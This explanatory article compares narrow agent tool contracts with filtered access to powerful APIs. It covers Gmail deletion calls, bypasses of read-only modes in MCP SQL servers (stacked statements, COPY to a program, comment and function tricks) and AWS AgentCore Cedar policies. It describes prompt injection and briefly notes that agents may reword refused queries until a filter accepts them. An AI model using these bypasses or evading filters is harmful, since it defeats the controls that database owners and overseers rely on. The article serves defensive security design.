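# Limiting AI agents: APIs that cannot express dangerous operations and filtered access to more powerful ones

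## Two ways to limit what an agent can do

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. A tool is an operation that the agent can request by name, with arguments, such as searching a mailbox, running a database query, or writing a file. Granados (2026) writes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that a model without tools can only suggest steps for a person to carry out one by one. With tools, the model carries out the steps itself, so its mistakes can affect the files and accounts it works with.

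Developers can limit the damage an agent does in two ways. They can give it an interface that has no way to request a dangerous operation, or they can keep a more powerful interface and put a check in front of it that refuses dangerous requests. The two approaches are hard to tell apart until someone makes a mistake in the agent, the check or the service behind the check.

### From text to action

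Brooker (2026), an engineer who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, points out in *Agent Safety is a Box* that running a language model produces text and changes nothing else in the world. A surrounding program reads the text and passes any tool request to a handler, the trusted program that carries it out. The handler usually needs a credential: a token, key or password that proves to a service what its holder may do. The service checks the credential, but the credential doesn't show whether a person, a script or a language model came up with the request.

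Many agents now get their tools from servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now governs it (Acharya and Gupta, *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, 2026). According to the specification's *Tools* page (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the agent's side sends `tools/list`, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the tool's arguments and their types. To use a tool, the agent's side sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments.

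The contract of an interface is the full set of requests it accepts, with their argument types and meanings. The number of tools is a poor measure of how much a contract allows. The specification's examples include a weather tool that takes one string, the place, and a database tool that takes two, a region and an SQL query. Although their schemas look similar, the place name can only select a forecast, while the query can be any SQL statement, including one that erases a table, unless something else prevents it.

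Labels on tools are only hints about what the tools do. An MCP server can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and an agent's software may use the mark to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation. But an untrusted server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway, as Model Context Protocol (2026) warns on the project's own blog. The post advises anyone who needs a guarantee to get it from the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime.

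Agents need such guarantees partly because they make ordinary mistakes, such as taking "clear out my inbox" to mean deletion. They are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text an agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. A mail assistant is especially exposed because anyone who knows the address can send it text. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in an email or web page. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that banning an agent from following any instructions it finds while working would severely limit it, because tool documentation also comes from outside and should change what the agent does.

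Training can make a model resist injection more often, but the resulting guarantee is only statistical. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this weak protection because if a model correctly refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests, an attacker will look for the remaining one per cent. They doubt that anyone can build provable defences on the model itself, and they want deterministic checks outside it. Brooker reaches the same view from a practical standpoint. The stakes are also rising. Stein, cited by Acharya and Gupta, studied 177,436 public MCP tools and found that the share that modify outside systems grew from 27 to 65 per cent between November 2024 and February 2026.

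### An assistant that may archive mail but never destroy it

A hypothetical company wants an assistant to tidy its employees' email. The assistant may archive messages, which removes them from the inbox but keeps them, but it must never permanently delete any.

One engineer writes a tool server with a single tool, `archive(message_id)`, so the agent can only ask it to archive a message. The server's contract is safe by construction if no request it accepts can cause the specified dangerous effect, in this case the loss of a message. A second engineer connects the agent to the company's whole mail API (application programming interface, the set of requests that one program accepts from another) and adds a filter that refuses one call, `delete`. A filter is a check that allows or refuses requests to an API that can do more than the agent should. The calls the agent can still make are its filtered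 view of the API.

In Google's real mail API, the colleague's list would block only one of three calls that delete messages. That call removes a message immediately and permanently, and Google's *Method: users.messages.delete* recommends moving the message to the trash instead. The client documentation that Debian distributes also lists `batchDelete`, which deletes many messages by their identifiers. A third call deletes a whole conversation and, according to Google's *Method: users.threads.delete*, every message in it. The colleague can easily add these two calls to his list, but only if he knows about them.

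Calls with harmless names are harder to filter. If the agent moves a message to the trash and the service empties the trash on a schedule, the message is gone a month later without any delete request passing through the filter. The API might also have a call for setting a retention rule, which tells the service to remove old mail automatically. Google's *Manage email storage with auto delete settings* describes such rules for organisations. An administrator can have expired messages moved to the trash, where they stay for 30 more days, or have them deleted permanently. One request to change a rule like this could destroy more mail than a thousand calls to `delete`. An administrator can also exempt messages with certain labels, so removing a label might cause a message to be deleted some weeks later.

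The single-tool contract includes none of these calls, but its safety still depends on what archiving does in this mail service. If the company had a retention rule that deleted archived mail after 60 days but kept mail in the inbox, `archive` would eventually delete messages, and the engineer's contract would not be safe by construction. That term also covers only the effect that someone has specified. A planted instruction could still make the assistant archive a fraud warning from the bank before the mailbox's owner has read it.

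The narrow contract makes the assistant less useful. When employees ask it to label messages as well, the engineer has to write and check a new tool, while her colleague may only have to change a line of configuration. This is tolerable for a fixed job like tidying mail. General-purpose agents are harder to serve, because nobody knows what they need until the user states a task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent told to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the right set of permissions changes. A fixed contract that covered every such task would have to be broad, and no single task would need most of it.

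### What somebody has to prove

A little notation makes the comparison exact. Let R be the set of requests that an interface accepts. For a request r, let exec(r) be the set of effects that follow when the handler carries it out, including those that follow a month later. Let D be the set of dangerous effects. A contract is safe by construction when

for every r in R: exec(r) ∩ D = ∅

that is, when no accepted request has a dangerous effect. A filter f sorts the requests in R into allowed and refused. Filtering succeeds when

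for every r in R with f(r) = allow: exec(r) ∩ D = ∅

Here R may contain any number of dangerous requests, as long as the filter refuses them all.

Suppose the colleague improves his filter until it allows only requests to archive a message. The allowed requests then form a contract of their own, and the agent can cause exactly the same effects through it as through the server with the single tool. A perfect filter is therefore as good as a safe contract, but the two designs differ in the work needed to show that the condition holds and in what happens after a mistake.

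To check her contract, the engineer reads one handler and works out what it does for any message identifier. Her colleague has to know exec(r) for every request r that his filter lets through, on an API that other people wrote and keep changing. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) described this difficulty in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it requires showing that one has anticipated every possible threat.

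The filter also has to interpret each request the same way as the service that will carry it out. If the two interpretations differ, the filter approves one request and the service performs another, a persistent problem for filters that inspect SQL. The filter must also be placed where the meaning of a request is visible. Some browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule against deleting mail is hard to apply to a click at certain coordinates. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system, ceLLMate, that instead applies its rules to the web requests the clicks trigger, since these show what the agent is asking the site to do.

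The effect of a mistake depends largely on what the filter does with a request its author never thought about. A denylist refuses the requests it names and permits the rest, while an allowlist permits only the requests it names. If the mail provider later adds a call named `purge`, an existing denylist lets it through and an existing allowlist blocks it. Saltzer and Schroeder call the rule behind the allowlist "fail-safe defaults" and credit it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argue that mistakes are easier to notice under this rule. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, so a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to let something through, which normal use may never reveal.

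An allowlist containing only `archive` is very close to the narrow contract, but the two fail differently. The calls that destroy mail still exist behind the allowlist, and the agent can reach them if someone turns the check off or if the check crashes in a way that lets requests through. If the single-tool server crashes, the agent can no longer archive mail.

### How to tell the designs apart

The engineer's handler calls the company's mail API, which still offers all its calls, including deletion. Most narrow contracts sit on top of a powerful API in this way. Saltzer and Schroeder described this arrangement as a protected subsystem, a set of programs that alone have direct access to some data and that other programs can call only at specified entry points. The power to delete mail has moved from the agent to the handler. A program's authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly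 or through other programs, and any authority it does not need for its task is excess authority. The archiving handler may have a great deal of excess authority.

The two designs differ in whether the handler forwards the agent's request or builds its own from a few typed values, so a short list of tools does not show which design is in use. The archiving handler takes one value, checks that it has the form of a message identifier and that the message belongs to this user, and then writes a request in which the operation is always "archive". If it instead inspected and passed along an operation and a body that the agent had composed, it would be a filter, however it was documented. A handler that pastes an unchecked identifier into a web address falls in between. Its value is typed in name only, because text from the agent can change which request the handler sends.

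Typed values are not enough on their own. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic example, a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

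The user had supplied a single value of the expected type. The problem arose because the compiler combined a name from the user with its own authority. Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects each. Refusing names in other directories would break a useful feature. Refusing names in the system directory would block people who were entitled to write there, and the directory did not yet exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed. His colleagues then let programs declare which of two authorities they were using for each request, but soon found applications that needed more than two. At one point the rule for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators.

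Hardy's own answer was the capability, which in security means an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants its use. The term dates from 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT used it in a design for computers that run many programs at once, according to the historical chapter *Early Capability Architectures*. Each computation had a list of capabilities, and each capability pointed to one object and specified what the computation could do with it, such as read it or write to it. Hardy's user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one, so the compiler would not need to check anything. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems differ fundamentally from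 systems that check permissions. They also defined precisely what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. Capability-safe programming languages apply the same idea to the code that an agent writes.

Ordinary agent tools mostly work with names. When an MCP server creates something that later calls will need, such as a shopping basket, it returns an identifier. In the words of the Model Context Protocol specification, "a handle is a name, not a capability". A server that knows who its callers are should therefore check on every call whether the caller may use that identifier. The `message_id` in the mail example is also a name. If one handler serves the whole company and doesn't check ownership, an employee's assistant can archive the director's mail, though it can't delete it because the operation is fixed. A tool such as `save_attachment(path)` lacks this protection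 because the danger lies in the value passed to it, as it did at Tymshare. Tool designers should therefore check whether every value an argument accepts is harmless.

A designer must also check whether the agent can reach the excess authority by another route. Saltzer and Schroeder asked the general question of whether there is any way a user named O'Hara could access file X. Answering it means checking O'Hara's permissions on the file, then whether O'Hara can change those permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. An agent has more routes to check. It may have a command line on the machine where the handler keeps its token, or a browser in which the user is already logged in to the mail service. In either case the agent can bypass the single tool, so the tool's contract protects nothing, even though the contract itself is safe. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle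 of complete mediation, that the system must check every access to every object, rules out such routes for both designs. Brooker would enforce it by running the agent in an environment whose network controls let traffic out only through the gateway where the checks take place. He adds in a footnote that the tools behind the gateway must not themselves allow anyone to use them for unexpected ends, which is the same problem Hardy described.

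### A smaller credential

With either design, developers can also give the handler a weaker credential, so that the service itself limits what the handler can do. This applies the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error.

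Gmail lets developers limit an application's permissions fairly finely. An application requests one or more scopes, which are named bundles of permissions, and the resulting token works only within them. Permanently deleting a message requires the scope for full mailbox access. Google tells developers to request that scope only if their application must delete mail immediately and permanently, bypassing the trash, because narrower scopes cover every other action. If a token has only narrower scopes, Google's server rejects requests for permanent deletion, even if the colleague's filter has failed or a thief has copied the token. An MCP server may also list only the tools that a request's credential permits, so that the agent does not attempt calls that would fail.

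The provider defines the scopes, however, and they don't fully enforce the company's rule that mail must never be lost. With the smaller token, a bug in the archiving handler can no longer permanently delete a message right away, but it could still move one to the trash, because the narrower scopes allow that. The owner would then have until the trash is next emptied to notice.

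## Database servers that promise read-only access

A company can put an MCP server between an AI agent and its sales database so that staff can ask questions about the data in ordinary language. The server's main tool usually takes SQL written by the agent and passes it to the database. SQL is the language programs use to query and change most databases. Because the agent's SQL may contain commands that erase data, many servers have a read-only mode that is meant to allow queries and block changes.

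Read-only mode is a filter, and since late 2024 researchers have found ways around it in many servers. Vivek (2026) reports in *MCP Servers for SQL* that the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand published bypasses for 14 SQL servers in July 2026, including MariaDB's official one. The bypasses exploited three kinds of flaw: denylists with gaps, checks that missed a second statement, and handlers that pasted tool arguments into SQL text. At least one bypass on PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, let Hildebrand run arbitrary code on the database's host. Vivek doesn't say how many bypasses exploited each kind of flaw or how many servers Hildebrand tested, so we can't calculate a failure rate. Researchers at Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers with an AI-supported tool and reported flaws in three, two of which involved SQL checks. They consider the three to be examples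 of a broader problem.

### What the text of a query leaves open

In SQL, SELECT retrieves rows, while INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE change them. A SELECT can also call functions, so these keywords alone don't show what a query will do. Some functions only calculate, but others disconnect another user, read a file on the database's host or update a table, and a company can add its own. The query contains only a function's name, and the effect depends on code stored in the database. Because that code can contain loops and conditions, no general procedure can decide for every function whether it will ever write data.

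Some database drivers also accept several statements in one string, separated by semicolons. A semicolon inside quoted text doesn't end a statement, so a check has to apply the database's own rules for quotes and comments to know where each statement ends.

Let q be the text of a query, and let s be the state in which it runs, including the stored functions, the connection's settings and the credential's permissions. The effects are then exec(q, s), but a text filter f sees only q, so the condition for successful filtering becomes

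for every q with f(q) = allow, and every state s that can arise: exec(q, s) ∩ D = ∅

The designer must also define D, the set of dangerous effects. "Read-only" may mean that no stored row changes, that no other user's work is disrupted, or that nothing happens outside the database. A single query can meet the first definition and violate the other two.

### Checks on words

The simplest filter checks only the first word of a query. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, describes a server from ExecuteAutomation with a tool called `read_query`, which accepted any string that began with "select". This check did not make the tool read-only, because the PostgreSQL driver also ran any statements that followed the first, and even a single SELECT could call a function that ends other users' connections. Liran Tal, who reported the flaw, used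 the tool to list the queries running on the server and then terminate one of them. The flaw is listed in the public CVE catalogue as CVE-2025-59333.

Akamai found the same first-word check in StarTree's server for Apache Pinot, an analytics database. That server also accepted requests over the network without a login, which helps explain the flaw's maximum severity score of 10.0. StarTree has since added a login option, which can keep strangers out, but the check is still just as weak for anyone who logs in.

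ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, had a tool called `run_sql_readonly` that converted each query string to capitals, searched it for words on a denylist and required an approved word at the start. Sawicki explains in *CVE-2026-48774* that the tool then sent the original string to MySQL over a connection that allowed several statements at once. The denylist omitted the commands that rename tables, lock tables or end connections. When Sawicki put a renaming command after a harmless SELECT, MySQL renamed the table but the tool returned only the SELECT's result, so an agent reading that response would have seen no sign of the change. The next query failed with an error because the tool had left unread results on the connection.

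A longer denylist has the same weakness, as a Postgres server from Amazon's awslabs project shows. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) attributes one flaw to "an incomplete list of disallowed inputs". HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, a security vendor's comparison of the versions before and after the fix, explains that the list contained SET, the command that changes a connection's settings, but the check matched it only as a whole word. The check therefore missed `set_config`, a PostgreSQL function that changes the same settings. Function names in double quotes could also get past the check. The fix added the missing names to the list and removed the quotes before checking.

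The same server had a more serious flaw. SQL's COPY command can export rows from a table, and one form of it sends them to a program that PostgreSQL starts on its own host. The command can therefore run operating system commands without changing any stored rows. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) warns that an outsider could plant such a command in material that a user's agent processes, and that the server might pass it to the database even in its default read-only mode. The attack required that the customer manage the PostgreSQL installation and that the server connect through a database account that was a superuser or had permission to run programs. A developer who connects with the administrator's account unintentionally meets the second condition.

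AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reports that comments inside a statement could let it bypass the read-only check in awslabs' MySQL server, because the check and the database parsed the text differently.

### A read-only transaction around the query

Anthropic's reference Postgres server relied on PostgreSQL's read-only transactions rather than trying to recognise dangerous words in the SQL. A transaction is a group of statements that a database treats as one unit, and PostgreSQL refuses ordinary writes inside a read-only one. For each request, the handler opened a read-only transaction, ran the agent's SQL and rolled the transaction back. A command to delete every table produced an error, as intended.

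Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) traces the failure to the driver, which accepted several statements in one string. PostgreSQL enforced the read-only transaction correctly, but the handler let the agent's text end it. Any statements after that ran with all the rights of the server's role, and the handler's later rollback could not undo them.

A role without write permissions would have stopped the writes, but one caller could still have disrupted another's queries. The server kept a pool of open connections and reused them for different callers. One caller could leave the transaction and set the query time limit to a millisecond, and almost every query from the next caller on that connection would fail. The setting lasted until the connection had been idle for ten seconds and the pool discarded it.

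Datadog Security Labs submitted a patch that fixes both problems. It sends the SQL as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to one statement, and closes the connection after every call. The maintainers received the first report on 27 November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Anthropic fixed the server's source code on 29 May 2025 and archived the project the same day, without publishing a corrected package. In August 2025 the old package still had about 21,000 downloads a week.

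### Checking the parsed query

A parser turns SQL into a tree that records the role of each part, which removes the guesswork about where a comment or statement ends. In its restricted mode, the open-source server Postgres MCP Pro parses SQL and checks function names against an allowlist. Because it permits only listed functions, this filter is much better than a search for forbidden words.

SQL lets a query use a function in place of a table, as a source of rows, and the check missed functions used this way. The parser marks them with a different kind of node, and OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) explains that the check skipped the names in those nodes. Although it refused unlisted functions in another part of the tree, it accepted any function here by default, as a denylist does. Functions that read files on the database's host therefore ran in restricted mode. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro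 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* rates the flaw 9.2 out of 10 and credits George Chen with finding it.

A filter can also leave some arguments unchecked. The server for Apache Doris, another analytics database, verifies each user's token, assigns a clearance level and validates the query. Akamai found that the server did not check the argument for the database's name, which the handler pasted in front of the SQL, so an attacker could put SQL in that argument. The validator also examined only the first part of the text.

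The records give these versions and fixes:

| Server | Check | Affected versions | Fix | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecuteAutomation database server | First word | Up to 1.1.0 | None listed | OSV |
| StarTree, for Apache Pinot | First word | Up to 1.1.0 | Login option added; check unchanged | Akamai |
| ProxySQL | First word and denylist | 4.0.6 to 4.0.8 | 4.0.9 | Sawicki |
| awslabs Postgres | Denylist | Before 1.1.7 | 1.1.7 | AWS |
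| awslabs MySQL | Read-only check defeated by comments | Up to 1.0.21 | 1.0.23 | AWS |
| Anthropic reference Postgres | Read-only transaction | Published package 0.6.2 | 0.1.4 of Zed Industries' version | Datadog Security Labs |
| Postgres MCP Pro | Parser and function names | Up to 0.3.0 | None listed | OSV |
| Apache Doris | Query validator | Up to 0.6 | Patch of 30 December 2025 | Akamai |

The ProxySQL flaw also affected an older series of releases, for which OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026) lists 3.0.9 as the corrected version. A single fix corrects both of Amazon's Postgres flaws, and according to HOL it appeared on 25 June 2026. AWS published its bulletins on 4 and 9 September, so anyone who waited for a warning before updating ran the flawed version for more than two months after the fix appeared.

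### An older record of the same mistakes

Operating-system researchers had met these problems two decades earlier. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) draws lessons from building Janus, a program that confined other programs by inspecting their system calls, which are their requests to the operating system. Janus allowed or refused each call according to a policy, much as an MCP server's filter does with SQL. The paper sorts the failures into five classes, four of which have close counterparts in the database servers. The fifth, the side effects of refusing a call, belongs with the problem of false refusals.

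One class of error occurs when a filter keeps its own record of the system's state and that record becomes wrong. Janus recorded the type of each network connection when a program opened it, because its policy allowed only one type on a certain port. But a program could close a connection and use a different system call to put another one under the same descriptor number. Janus then applied its rule to the old connection's type. Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code and several other people read it, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite some years later. The reference Postgres server had a simpler version of the same fault, because its handler relied on a read-only transaction that the agent's text had already closed.

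A filter may also reproduce the system's rules incorrectly. Janus's own code for working out which file a path referred to overlooked several cases. Janus eventually used the operating system's path-resolution code instead, which also made Janus several hundred lines shorter. A word search over SQL is a crude substitute for the database's parser, so the two will probably handle some comments and quotation marks differently.

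Programs could also get around Janus's restrictions indirectly. A program that was not allowed to open any file could still create one by crashing, because the system would write the program's memory to disk. Databases have similar indirect paths through functions that read files and exports that start programs, which a designer thinking about tables may overlook.

Garfinkel illustrates the fourth class, choosing a safe subset of a complicated interface, with a series of failed repairs. A program could redirect a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, after Janus had checked it. Garfinkel considered forbidding programs from creating links to protected files, but older links remained. Forbidding them from renaming links as well did not help, because a program could rename the directory that contained a link. Even refusing to open links did not cover those in the middle of a path.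 The awslabs denylist grew in a similar way, with each repair covering forms that the previous version had missed.

Race conditions, the remaining class, matter less here. Under Janus, a second process could sometimes change a system call's arguments after they were checked but before the call ran. An MCP handler holds its own copy of the SQL string, so an outsider cannot alter it after the check. Races remain a concern for state that callers share, such as the settings on Datadog's pooled connections. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) revisits the pitfalls of intercepting system calls.

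### Leaving the decision to the database

Garfinkel's advice was to "let the kernel do the work" (the kernel is the core of the operating system). For SQL, this means letting the database enforce permissions. The database checks a role's rights after it has parsed the statement and found the tables and functions it refers to, so no second program has to predict how the database will interpret the text.

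For read-only use, AWS recommends a dedicated role that may connect, use the necessary schemas (named groups of tables) and run SELECT on them. AWS describes this role as the strongest control and keeps its denylist as a second layer. For its MySQL server, AWS calls read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and the database user's permissions the effective boundary. Exasol's *Security and guardrails* describes an MCP server that does no filtering of its own, so the agent can write if the server's database user can.

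Vivek's argument that a role with only SELECT permission cannot write, whatever SQL arrives, is nearly right, but in PostgreSQL such a role can still cause a write if it may call a function that runs with the permissions of its owner instead of its caller. This is an example of Hardy's confused deputy. *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check* lists these functions as a remaining gap even in the one reviewed server that parses SQL properly. An administrator who grants SELECT therefore also has to check which functions the role may call.

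AWS also advises operators to make transactions read-only for the whole role. In standard PostgreSQL, a connection can change this default, so it cannot replace the permissions. Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes a stricter setting for Google's hosted version. An operator can lock it when a connection opens, and nobody can then reverse it on that connection. The database then refuses new writable transactions and, by default, functions with side effects, including those that disconnect other users. If the operator puts the setting in the connection's address, an older database that doesn't support it rejects the connection instead of continuing without protection.

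Limiting each request to one statement is a useful but smaller remedy. It would have stopped the escape from Anthropic's read-only transaction and the extra command that Sawicki sent through ProxySQL. Bypasses that need only one statement would still have worked, including a SELECT that calls a harmful function, an export that starts a program, and calls to the file-reading functions in Postgres MCP Pro.

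A role that cannot write may still be able to read far more than the task requires. The documentation for Magebit's *magento2-mcp-db-tools*, which runs only guarded SELECT queries on an online shop's database, warns that the tool gives an agent bulk read access to production data. SELECT permission does not distinguish customer addresses and password hashes from other data. The administrator can grant access only to selected tables, or to views, which are stored queries that leave out sensitive columns. PostgreSQL can also restrict which rows each role sees. These measures work only if the server uses the intended role. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, discusses an agent that read customer messages while connected with a role exempt from the row rules, a combination that makes a leak possible.

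As the ExecuteAutomation case showed, a SELECT on the database's own records can also return the text of queries that other users are running, which may contain names or account numbers. A resource-intensive query from a read-only role can still slow the database for everyone, so Vivek recommends time limits and a maximum number of rows.

### Fixed queries with typed values

A developer can avoid judging the agent's SQL by writing the SQL in advance. The agent then calls a tool such as `customer_orders(customer_id, start_date, end_date)`, and the handler always uses the same statement:

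`SELECT id, ordered_on, total FROM orders WHERE customer_id = $1 AND ordered_on BETWEEN $2 AND $3`

The three numbered marks are placeholders. The database receives the statement separately from the values and treats each value as data, so text in an argument cannot add a second statement or change which table the query reads. Google's open-source MCP Toolbox for Databases lets developers define tools this way. The developer has to check one fixed statement instead of everything the query language can express. If that statement has no dangerous effect for any value, the contract is safe by construction.

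Datadog Security Labs points out that this is the usual solution in ordinary applications, where letting users supply whole SQL statements would count as a vulnerability. Developers give agents more freedom because people want to ask questions that nobody prepared for. Suppose a sales manager wants revenue, returns or profit by region, product, salesperson or month. Combining the three measures with the four groupings takes 12 queries, and grouping by two of them at once adds 18 more. A placeholder cannot stand for a column name, so the developer must write these queries separately or let the handler choose from an approved list of columns.

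Even with 30 fixed queries, the manager could not find out whether customers who complained in March later bought less, unless someone had written a query connecting complaints with orders. An agent could fetch both lists and compare them, but for a large company this would mean reading thousands of rows that the database could have summarised in one. Investigations are harder still, because someone looking for the cause of a fall in revenue chooses each query after seeing the last result, and may first need to find out what the tables contain. Fixed queries suit recurring questions, such as the status of an order, much better than exploration.

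They also leave open whose data the agent may read. In the example, `customer_id` is a name and not a capability, so an agent serving one customer could request another's orders. When several client companies share a database, Vivek recommends taking the client's identity from the login and never from an argument that the model fills in. The server can attach that identity to the current transaction, where the database's row-level access rules can use it. If the server attaches it to the whole connection, a connection pool may later give that connection to another client with the old identity still attached.

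### Harmless queries that a filter refuses

Vulnerability databases record filters that allow too much. People don't file CVE reports when a filter refuses a harmless query, so these errors are harder to count, although users may encounter them more often.

The first-word check in ExecuteAutomation's server rejected every query that began with WITH, a common way to name an intermediate result before selecting from it. Adding WITH to the approved words would have allowed these queries, but PostgreSQL also lets a WITH clause contain a command that changes data. A check on the first word must therefore either reject legitimate reads or allow writes, while a parser can distinguish the two.

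Word denylists can reject harmless queries for stranger reasons. An employee's search of support tickets for the phrase "please delete my account" contains a forbidden word inside quoted text. A check that matches parts of words, as ProxySQL's did, can also mistake a column called `updated_at` for an UPDATE command if UPDATE is on its list. Developers have a reason to loosen the check after each refusal and to tighten it after each bypass.

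Parsing removes many of these errors, but not all. A function allowlist blocks a company's own harmless functions until someone adds them. If the parser follows an older version of SQL than the database, it may reject new syntax that the database would run. Sometimes the refusal is deliberate. Garfinkel proposed forcing programs to open files in a way that Janus could easily verify and refusing every other way, including some that were safe. Similarly, awslabs' repaired server blocks a family of functions that connect the database to other machines, even when the operator has enabled writing. HOL notes that these functions could give an attacker access to internal network services. Blocking them also prevents companies from using them to read from a second database.

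The database's own protections can also block harmless operations. By default, Google Cloud's read-only sessions block every function that a customer has written in a procedural language, even one that only converts currencies. An administrator can install an extension that allows these languages again and label certain built-in functions as permitted or forbidden. The database still blocks new writable transactions, so a mistake in the labels is less dangerous than a gap in a text filter.

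Refusing a request can also cause problems. Garfinkel found programs that tried to give up administrator rights, ignored the error when the call failed and carried on with those rights. An agent is more likely to notice the error, but it may respond by rewording the query until the filter accepts it, or by answering from incomplete data. Where possible, Garfinkel preferred to give a program its own copy of a sensitive resource so that its requests could succeed harmlessly. A company can likewise give an agent a disposable copy of its database. The agent can then run queries that a strict filter would refuse, and a mistaken deletion affects only the copy. The copy still has to run on an isolated machine under a restricted role, and it contains the same private data as the original.

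## A refund tool behind a policy gateway

A tool call with a few typed arguments is easier to filter than a SQL query, which can contain almost anything. A request to refund 120 dollars on order 12346 carries the order number and the amount in separate fields, so a check can compare the amount with a limit without parsing a query. If the check runs outside the agent, and the agent has no other route to the payment service, no text that the model reads can change the result of the check.

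Brooker makes the strongest case for this design. Developers want agents because they can handle cases that nobody planned for, but that flexibility makes it hard to guarantee anything by constraining how the model thinks. He argues that training and careful prompts help an agent succeed more often, but a guarantee has to come from a deterministic layer around it. In his example, the layer around a refund agent allows only one refund per order and caps it at the purchase price. The company then knows the most it can lose to refunds, even if someone invents a new prompt injection.

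The design also suits large organisations. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security and compliance teams can set such rules without changing the agent's code. They can also write rules for third-party tools that they couldn't narrow themselves.

### How the gateway decides

AgentCore is Amazon's service for running agents. An agent runs in an isolated environment, the Runtime, and sends its tool calls to the Gateway, which checks each one against policies before forwarding it. Operators write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, or in English, which the service converts to Cedar.

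Every Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. It states who may or may not call which tool through which gateway, and it can add conditions on the arguments. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out how the engine combines them:

1. If any forbid policy matches the request, the engine refuses it.
2. If no forbid policy matches and at least one permit policy does, the engine allows it.
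3. If nothing matches, the engine refuses it.

The permit policies therefore work as an allowlist. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* confirms that an engine with no policies refuses everything. Some setup faults also cause refusals. For example, AWS warns that the gateway refuses every tool call if its own role lacks permission to evaluate policies.

Other settings can leave the agent unrestricted. An operator can attach the policy engine in `LOG_ONLY` mode, which AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends for testing. The engine then logs its decisions without enforcing them. Individual policies have the same setting, so a forbid policy that someone forgot to activate blocks nothing.

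The network matters more, because Brooker's argument depends on the Runtime blocking traffic to anywhere except the Gateway, and operators have to configure that. AWS's documentation for its Python deployment library says the Runtime's default network mode is `PUBLIC`, which has internet access, and describes it as suitable for less sensitive uses. In that mode, an agent that can run code and obtains a payment credential could call the payment service directly.

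### What the printed policy checks

Brooker prints a Cedar policy that permits calls to a tool named `process_refund`. Its two substantive conditions are that the user is `refund-agent` and that

`context.input.amount < 500`

The policy contains neither of the rules from his prose. He offers it as an illustration of the language and doesn't claim that it implements them. A careful refund tool might check both rules itself. But if it checks neither, the agent can repeatedly refund 499 dollars on a 40-dollar order, and twenty such calls would cost the company 9,980 dollars.

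The policy ensures that amount(r) < 500 for every request r it allows, but it doesn't limit the total, which can reach 499n after n calls in whole dollars. The prose rules would require amount(r) ≤ price(order(r)) and at most one refund for each order. The price and the number of earlier refunds are in the company's order records and history, but the Cedar policy has access only to the request and the caller's identity. Adding a `purchase_price` argument to the tool would not help, because the agent would supply both numbers the policy compares.

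The permit doesn't prevent other policies from allowing larger refunds. Cedar evaluates each policy independently, so if a colleague later adds a broad permit covering every tool on the gateway, the same user can issue a refund of 5,000 dollars. A forbid policy for amounts of 500 dollars or more would keep the limit in place whatever permits people add.

Even a policy this short can contain errors. AWS's documentation has a nearly identical example that is supposed to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but its condition is also `amount < 500`, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The condition also accepts negative amounts, and the effect of a refund of -$300 depends on the payment service. If that service counts in cents, the limit is $5.

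Both printed policies also join the tool's name to its target's name with two underscores, while other AWS examples use three. Assuming the engine compares names exactly, a permit with the wrong name never applies, so every refund is blocked. A forbid with the same mistake won't block any refunds. AWS generates a schema from the gateway's tools, and checking a policy against it should catch a wrong name, but this check can't detect that 500 was the wrong number.

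### Letting the handler look up the price

The alternative is a narrower tool, `refund_order(order_id)`. The agent chooses the order and the handler does the rest:

1. It checks that this caller may refund this order.
2. It looks up what the customer paid.
3. It records the refund in a table that accepts only one entry per order.
4. It tells the payment service to return that amount, using the order number as a reference so that the service can recognise a repeated instruction.

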